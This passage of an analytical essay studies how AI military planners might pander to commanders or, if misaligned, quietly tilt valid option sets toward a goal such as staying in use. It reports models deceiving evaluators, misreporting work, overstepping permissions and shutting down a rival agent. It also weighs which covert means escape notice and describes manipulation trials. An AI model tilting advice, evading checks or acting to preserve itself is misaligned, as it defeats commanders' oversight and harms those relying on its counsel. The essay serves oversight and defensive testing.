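An adviser can distort his advice even if he has no career to protect and agrees with the decision-maker about which option is best. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) show this in *Pandering to Persuade* with an example that also fits the river crossing. The staff knows how much each crossing is worth and wants the commander to choose the better one. The ford is worth 1 or 7, with equal chances, and the bridge is worth 4 or 6. The commander knows only those odds. He can also ask the division for a day's delay, which is worth 5.2 to him and nothing to the staff.

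If the staff always recommended the better crossing, it would recommend the ford only when the ford was worth 7, and the commander would accept. It would recommend the bridge when the bridge was worth 4 or 6, an average of 5, and he would choose the delay instead. So when the ford is worth 1 and the bridge 4, the staff is tempted to recommend the ford, because it prefers a crossing worth 1 to a delay worth nothing to it.

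In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by behaving differently, the staff gives in to this temptation a third of the time. Because it recommends the weaker bridge less often, its bridge recommendations are worth 5.2 on average, the same as the delay. The commander accepts all of the staff's ford recommendations and a quarter of its bridge recommendations. The staff leans toward the ford, although it is worth less on average, because a recommended ford looks better than a recommended bridge.

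The commander's average result is 5.75. He would get 6 by letting the staff decide, and Che and colleagues prove that delegating is better than taking advice whenever the advice involves pandering. But this assumes that the adviser ranks the crossings as the commander does, and nobody can take that for granted with an AI planner.

Che and colleagues distinguish their result from theories in which advisers distort their advice to protect their careers. In their model, the adviser distorts advice only to win the current decision. An AI planner could therefore pander if its training rewarded it for getting plans accepted.

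### What takes the place of a career

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to imitate example answers. They may next train it on people's choices between answers and on tasks that software can score. The operator, the organisation that deploys the model, adds its own instructions.

Training on human approval resembles working for Prendergast's boss, because a person who doesn't know the right answer may reward the one he already believes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated sycophantic (overly flattering or agreeable) answers as better and trusted the model more. The advice concerned personal conflicts, though. The humans in the comparison also weren't the users' subordinates,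 and a captain might affirm his colonel more often than a stranger would.

Approval training may not be the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. On three measures of sycophancy, the versions trained only on text and example answers scored at least 92 percent as high as the versions also trained on approval. Approval training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The finished models abandoned correct answers to maths and medical questions 43 to 68 percent of the time when a user pressured them.

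Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame than people's preferences. Larger models may behave differently. Other models already trained for approval wrote many of the example answers, so approval could still have had an indirect effect.

Training on task scores can avoid Prendergast's problem, though not reliably. A developer who knows the right answer can reward accuracy instead of agreement, but in one of the three models, agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points after the final training stage, which used tasks with checkable answers. Military plans rarely have a known right answer, so a developer would probably have to score them in a simulation. A planner trained on the scoring rule from the COA-GPT experiment would learn to favor plans that destroy units and cross bridges, even when the commander cared more about something else.

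*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* points out that developers' choices about training data, fine-tuning and model design also build value judgments into a model's military suggestions. This is perhaps the closest thing an AI planner has to service loyalty, since the developer's assumptions can favour certain kinds of force even though no one in the headquarters chose those assumptions.

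The operator's wording can also matter. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) labelled one copy of a small OpenAI model a "senior expert and team leader" and an identical copy a "junior trainee". The labels produced a 35-point gap in how often the copies deferred to each other, and the gap disappeared when both had equal status. COA-GPT's standing instruction was to act as a commander's assistant. Nobody appears to have tested whether a planner told to act as an independent critic would contradict the commander more often.

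### How much current models defer

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far a model's stated support for a claim moves with the user's apparent belief. The study tested 18 models using roughly 11,000 prompts on 349 claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each one. A score of 0 means the user's belief makes no difference, and 100 means the model's position moves as far as the user's, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the claim is true).

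Some prompts asked a question and others assigned a task. The last column below is based on the task score. It shows how likely a model would consider a claim when the user seems 90 percent sure of it, if the model considers the same claim 50 percent likely when the user seems undecided.

| Model | Score in conversation | Score on tasks | Where the 50 percent estimate moves on a task |
|---|---|---|---|
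| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 | 60% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 | 60% |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 | 81% |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 | 82% |

All 18 models deferred more on tasks, and drafting courses of action is a task. A commander who writes "the ford is too deep, so give me three bridge crossings" has given an order and made a factual claim. The planner should follow the order, but it should also tell the commander if its data contradict the claim. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth clearly mattered, and note that a model can complete the work and still flag a doubtful assumption.

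The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the scores. Other AI models judged the answers, and the choice of judge changed task scores by 6 to 34 points. None of the prompts was a military planning problem, and each exchange lasted a single turn.

An AI planner that doesn't defer to its user may still defer to the documents it is given. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to trivia questions saying that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. With the note, seven of eight models got wrong 45 to 88 percent of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Claims from users who said they were experts usually had less effect. In three models, the researchers could suppress deference to sources while leaving much of the deference to users in place, so training against flattery may not fix both kinds of deference.

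Some deference to sources is sensible, because a planner that ignored verified intelligence would be useless. The danger is that a staff officer's guess about the river could go into a database, get an official label and come back as the planner's finding.

Rank might have a similar effect. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models medical questions with a wrong hint. When they credited the hint to a board-certified physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60 percent to between 15 and 34 percent. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect. In one case, a model correctly worked out a patient's condition, then chose the physician's answer, which contradicted its reasoning. A staff might catch such a mistake by checking whether a planner's recommendation follows from its march times and depths.

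*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found instead that claimed expertise made little difference, but that opinions stated in the first person had more effect than those stated in the third person. A commander who types his own guidance might therefore sway an AI planner whatever his rank.

### Steering a commander toward himself

A sycophantic planner recommends whatever the commander already prefers, which strengthens that preference. Suppose 60 of 100 commanders lean toward the bridge and 40 toward the ford. If one in five of each group changes his mind after reading a neutral set of options, 56 choose the bridge. If the planner is sycophantic and only one in twenty of each group changes his mind, 59 choose it.

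The planner's steering power is 15 points, because 95 commanders choose the option it recommends and only 80 would have chosen that option from a neutral set. But the force as a whole has moved only 3 points toward the bridge, because the planner follows each commander's leaning and the shifts toward the two crossings mostly cancel out. If all 100 commanders had leaned toward the bridge, the force would have moved the full 15 points. Sycophancy therefore changes a force's decisions most when its commanders already lean the same way.

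An experimenter who records only the final choices would miss most of this, so he should also ask the commanders for their first view.

A commander can test for sycophancy more easily in software than in people, because he can't make his staff forget what he said yesterday. With an AI planner, he can open two fresh sessions and state a preference for the bridge in one and the ford in the other. If the recommendation changes with his preference, it gives him almost no information about which crossing is better. For the real draft, he could give the planner the mission and its limits without naming the option he favours, but he would also have to keep that preference out of the files it reads.

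### Who answers for a bad option set

The prospect of being relieved or court-martialed makes officers more careful. An army can't deter an AI planner this way, but it can investigate the planner's recommendations more thoroughly. Investigators can give the same version of the AI the same order and files, then change one detail at a time, such as the recorded depth of a river, to see whether its recommendation changes. This wouldn't work as well with a colonel, because he would remember his first decision and how it turned out.

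The developer can then retrain the planner, though this may introduce new faults, or the army can withdraw it. An army might be less willing to withdraw the planner than to relieve a colonel, because every headquarters may have come to depend on the planner.

The commander still answers for the decision. Holding him responsible doesn't show the army what to fix, however, because several other people could have caused or caught the error. If the planner wrongly left out the ford, the cause might be any of these:

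| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The files gave the wrong depth | The section that supplied the figure |
| The standing instructions told the planner to prefer bridges | The office that wrote them |
| The planner repeated the commander's guess as a fact | The developer, or the commander by asking an open question |
| A reviewer had the right depth but didn't compare it with the draft | The reviewer |
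| Tests had already revealed the fault | The official who approved the planner for use |

With this many people involved, each can blame another. The planner's logs would help show who was responsible, provided they also record the model version, the files it read and the commander's own messages. Logs alone aren't enough to trace a fault back to training. Yang and colleagues could compare the training stages only because the developers had published their data and intermediate versions, which most developers don't do. An army that wants to hold a developer responsible may need to write access to that material into the contract.

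An army could also require a named officer to sign each option set as his own work and list what he checked. Signing would give him a personal reason to measure the river. But he would also be concerned about promotion, and might sign most readily when the software's options matched the commander's view.

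## Whether a misaligned planner would find the format useful

An officer who approves an AI planner's options for crossing a river can measure the river and check the march times himself, but he will find it harder to learn why the planner recommended a bridge. The planner may recommend bridges too often by accident, perhaps because its training text describes more bridge crossings than fords. Someone may also have biased it deliberately, such as a developer who sells bridging equipment or an intruder who planted misleading text in its files. Or the planner may be misaligned and recommend bridges because they serve a goal of its own.

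Developers publish some evidence on inserted tilts. The August *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. But when Opus 5.5 worked as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

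A planner with its own goal might tilt only some option sets and behave differently during a test. That would make it harder to deal with than an unintended tilt, which has no purpose, or an inserted one, which serves a person investigators can look for.

### The case for tilting the options

Suppose the planner's goal is to stay in use. A bridge crossing sends hundreds of vehicles over on a tight timetable that staff or software must revise all night. A ford crossing needs only a short order, and the brigade could run it with its network switched off. Both options are valid, but a planner with this goal would recommend the bridge, and it could do so without writing anything false. The commander would sign the order. If the attack went badly, investigators would find that the options were accurate and that a human had made the decision.

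Anthropic takes the general possibility seriously. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines sabotage broadly enough to include a model manipulating an organisation's decision-making in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, and lists "decision sabotage within major governments" as one of eight pathways to harm.

The argument that a misaligned planner would use option sets in this way needs five premises:

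1. The planner has a goal that persists from one planning task to the next.
2. It can predict, at least roughly, what the commander will choose from a given set.
3. Several valid options differ in how much they do for that goal.
4. Nobody notices the tilt.
5. Writing the options serves the goal better than supplying false intelligence, altering the criteria or changing how units carry out the plan.

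If each of the five premises had even odds and was independent of the others, the chance that all five hold would be 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. But a planner able to pursue a goal consistently would probably also be good at predicting people. If a lasting goal always came with the skill to predict the commander and avoid notice, only three uncertain premises would remain, and the chance would be 1 in 8.

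### Goals that outlast a task

An AI planner may start every mission with no memory of the last one. It could still have a lasting goal, because every session uses the same weights, the numbers set during training. Copies in different headquarters would then share that goal without communicating.

Anthropic's account of its own incidents suggests a shorter-lived kind of misalignment. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and in August the UK AI Security Institute reported another. The testers had deliberately run the models without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete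 a narrow task.

A planner with those faults might slant a set of options to get it approved, but it would be pursuing only the task in front of it. Like flattery, these slants would mostly cancel out across commanders with different leanings.

OpenAI found a related fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and in some did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model also used outside tools and services without permission. OpenAI plans to look for the cause and to train the same base model further, rewarding the right behaviour.

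The fault may be hard to train away. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that got better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. All three accounts draw on one Wall Street Journal report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

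This evidence shows that a recent model, GPT-6.1 Astra, can misreport its own work, but not that it had a lasting goal. A planner with that fault might log that it had war-gamed the ford when it had not, so the army would need separate software to record which simulations the planner ran.

In tests, Claude Mythos 5 showed behaviour closer to a preference that could carry over from task to task. The Japanese trade article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (ITmedia) reports that the model sometimes misled evaluators about the quality of its work, and that it shut down a rival agent when several were competing for resources. It also refused or resisted some tasks it judged unethical, and tried to negotiate the scope of tasks it had permission to do. Testers designed these situations to elicit extreme behaviour.

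A planner with that kind of moral judgment might oppose a high-casualty assault in every headquarters that asked for one. Mythos 5 objected openly, though, and a commander can overrule an open objection. He can't overrule the planner if it omits the assault from the options without telling him. Clinton's officials at least knew that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs was holding back options against al-Qaeda.

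Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour in general, from misalignment that depends on the context. In August it argued that severe pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone undiscovered in the models covered. It claimed only that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment was low, and acknowledged that some forms might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected. A goal that affected only military planning would be context-dependent, but every headquarters that used the planner would be exposed to it.

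ITmedia reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, and kept it at "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model got the best scores so far on an automated audit of its behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios, and was much less likely than recent models to act outside its boundaries. The company acknowledges that its alignment testing still has limits.

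These ratings are less useful to an army than they seem, because they concern catastrophic harm. In February, Anthropic said it was prioritizing versions of the threat that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. A planner that moved 5 river crossings in every 100 might fall far below that threshold and still matter a good deal to the army using it.

Outside checks on the ratings are limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but made no redactions. METR (2026) also tested Opus 5.5's ability to speed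 up AI research before the model's release, but did not try to assess its alignment.

These findings show models that deceive or overstep while carrying out a task, but none shows a model slanting a set of military options. They give at most a hint of preferences that might last beyond the task, so the premise of a lasting goal, on which the rest of the argument depends, is possible but unsupported.

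### Predicting what the commander will choose

A planner could gain something with little information about a particular commander, because it could rely on some commanders accepting its recommendation, much as people accept a default. To gain more, it would need information about how much this commander would tolerate before sending the options back.

The agenda-setter model can show what poor prediction costs the planner. Suppose the commander's ideal is again 40 and the planner's is 70, but the planner knows only that the highest level he will accept lies somewhere between 50 and 70, with every value equally likely. If he rejects the offer, he gets his ideal of 40. An offer of x then moves him, on average, by:

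(x − 40) × (70 − x) ÷ 20

The average shift is largest when x is 55. The commander accepts that offer three times in four, so it moves him 11.25 points on average. If the planner knew his limit exactly, it could move him an average of 20 points, so uncertainty about the limit removes almost half the gain. It also means he rejects a quarter of the sets, which may lead him to examine the rest more closely.

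How much a real planner would know about the commander depends on the headquarters. It would normally have his planning guidance and may also have records of his past choices. An honest planner needs much of the same information to write useful options, but it doesn't need to know which crossing he privately prefers. A commander who keeps that preference out of the files to guard against flattery also makes himself harder to predict.

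The experiments on cadets, soldiers and shoppers measured average effects across groups, so they don't show that software can predict what an individual brigade commander will do. A commander's choices may also be too few and too varied for anyone to learn a reliable pattern.

### What a river crossing could do for a planner

Most goals that people worry about in AI systems have little to do with how a force crosses a river. Seven of the eight pathways that Anthropic listed in February concern AI research, computer code, training data or a model running copies of itself without permission. A planner that wanted to influence the training of its successors, for example, would gain nothing by steering a commander toward a bridge rather than a ford.

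The premise is more plausible at higher headquarters, where an option set might concern which networks to defend, whether to give software more authority, or whether to strike another country's data centres. It is also more plausible for goals tied directly to the fighting. If training had made a planner so averse to casualties that it overrode its instructions, nearly every set would contain some options that served that goal better than others.

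The share of decisions that matter to a planner's goal limits its cumulative steering. With a steering power of 25 percentage points, a planner could change 1,000 of 4,000 decisions if all of them mattered, but only 50 if one in twenty did.

The Army's validity tests limit the gain as well, because a planner whose options pass them can't send the brigade into a hopeless attack. But the tests limit the harm to the mission more than the benefit to the planner. Suppose the commander would value the bridge and the ford equally. He would lose nothing that night by choosing the bridge, but that choice might do everything the planner's goal requires. The requirement that options differ significantly could even help the planner, because options that differ in phasing or in their use of reserves are also likely to differ in how much they depend on software.

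So a planner would have the most room to pursue its own goal in close decisions, where the commander has the least reason to care which option is chosen. The damage might appear somewhere other than the battlefield. In the invented example, a hundred brigades would each win their crossings but come to depend a little more on the planner.

### Whether anyone would notice

The most direct evidence on hidden objectives comes from *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial with 233 people. Each participant faced three invented situations. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every situation had four options, one of which was best for the person described. For the products, the other three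 were a likely scam, an item over the stated budget and a cheap item with recurring fees.

Participants rated the options, talked with an AI system for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the systems ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, since replaced by newer models. A neutral version tried to help the user. A manipulative version had a hidden objective and a scoring scheme. It earned 100 points if the user came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others, and none for the best option. A second manipulative version had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt and false urgency.

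| Change in the person's top choice | Neutral version | Manipulative version | Manipulative version with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Products: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The product figures come from the trial's results section, but the abstract gives 35.8 percent for the neutral version and 62.3 percent for the manipulative one. The results section is probably right, because the four possible outcomes (the two kinds of change, keeping a harmful choice, and keeping the best choice) add up to 100 percent only with its figures. In both sets of figures, the hidden objective made harmful changes much more common, by 33 percentage points in the results section and 26 in the abstract.

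Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective alone is enough to sway people. But the version without the list also had instructions to think about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before it replied, so it may have used similar tactics. The trial therefore shows only that a model didn't need the list to sway people.

Few participants remarked on the manipulation. Among those choosing products, 13.2 percent of people who used the manipulative version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9 percent of those whose version also had the tactics. For emotional problems, the figures were 8.1 and 9.8 percent. The researchers didn't ask about motives directly, so more people may have had suspicions. Between 76 and 87 percent of people in the manipulative groups called the system helpful.

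The trial can't be used to measure how strongly a planner could steer commanders, because a harmful change could be a move from one harmful option to another and didn't have to be toward the option the system favoured. People choosing products did rate the favoured option higher after talking with the manipulative version (7.04 out of 10) than after talking with the neutral one (5.74).

The trial also differs greatly from a headquarters. The researchers told the systems to manipulate people, so the results show what a model can do, not whether it would do so unprompted. The systems persuaded people in conversation and didn't write the options. A commander who only reads a briefing has less contact with the planner than the participants had with the systems. He also knows his subject, while the participants were members of the public paid about £8 to make hypothetical choices. Every version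 of the system could see each participant's personality traits, so the trial doesn't show whether that information helped.

The participants had an easier task than a commander in one respect, because they could find some of the harmful options by comparing the price with the budget. In a valid option set, the option that serves the planner's goal might have no such flaw, and a reviewer looking for false statements or pushy language might find none.

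A planner's recommendations stay on file, so reviewers can compare them whole. They can give the planner the same mission twice, changing one detail that has no military importance. If they suspect that the planner favours plans that keep it in use, one version could have software revise the bridge timetable and the other could have an equally quick clerk do it. An unbiased planner should make the same recommendation in both cases.

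Suppose he does this with 200 invented missions and the two recommendations differ in 30 of the pairs. Some differences are normal because a model's answers vary from run to run, but chance should produce the bridge about equally often in each version. If, in 24 of those 30 pairs, the planner recommended the bridge only in the version where software kept the timetable, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance would be about 1 in 700.

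Unlike a count of recommendations, this test doesn't need evenly matched plans, because it compares each mission only with itself. But the inspector has to guess what the planner's goal might be. An uneven split would show a bias but wouldn't prove that the planner had a goal, since the bias could have come from its training text.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. In August, Anthropic listed among the limits of its own analysis that such awareness may be more common than it believes. It also argued that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but allowed that they might be stronger than they look. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview treats secret keeping as a separate capability to assess, alongside careful and decisive action.

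Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which concerned Claude Opus 4, found strong reassurance against harms that would require long, highly reliable work without detection. Tilting one option set takes a few seconds and doesn't fit that description, but tilting hundreds in the same direction while a hundred staffs and an inspector are watching comes much closer. The finding therefore gives some comfort about tilting on that scale, though the reassurance may have weakened because models have become far more capable since then.

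### Compared with other ways to interfere

A misaligned system with access to more than the options might have better ways to get what it wants. Each has a different weakness:

| Means | What it could achieve | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted option set | A different choice among valid plans | A rival drafter's set, or the same mission in different words |
| False intelligence | The rejection of a good plan, or the choice of a bad one | A staff section's own figure, or a patrol sent to look |
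| Altered criteria | A different winner in the comparison table | The criteria and weights that the commander approved |
| Changes in execution | A result that the commander never chose | Reports from the battalions, and records of the orders sent |

A misaligned planner can influence a commander more by reporting false intelligence than by tilting the set of options. If it reports a false depth for the ford, even a commander who had thought of crossing there will drop the idea, and the validity tests no longer limit what the planner gains. But an engineer can measure the river and expose the false figure. Investigators would then have a specific error to ask the developer about, whereas a planner's preference for one good plan over another could have many innocent explanations.

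A misaligned planner would gain less by altering the criteria, because a commander who has adjusted the weights himself may notice the change. Even if he doesn't, anyone can recalculate the table with the original weights.

A planner that only drafts can't change how units carry out a plan, but an agent that also sends orders or schedules trucks could, without having to predict the commander's choice. Its interference would show up quickly, because a company that expected fuel at midnight would report that none had come. The misbehaviour reported in 2026 looks more like this direct interference than like careful drafting, since models broke into systems, used tools without permission, shut down a rival and misdescribed their own work.

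That record is weak evidence about which means a misaligned system would prefer, because direct interference is the kind people are most likely to discover. The owner complains after a break-in, but people might never notice that a planner had left the ford out of its options.

Option-writing is therefore a misaligned planner's best means of influence mainly when it has no other. An army can create that situation by letting the planner read intelligence but not edit it, leaving the criteria to the commander, and sending orders through separate systems. The planner would then influence decisions through the text it writes, where bias gains it least per decision and inspectors can test for bias before the planner reaches a headquarters. In February, Anthropic judged serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing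 it, and highly plausible if models routinely did such work with very little oversight. Models have steadily become more capable of such work, so protection depends increasingly on human review. An army would have to do much of that review itself, since Anthropic also said that it knows less about how other organisations use its models than about its own use.
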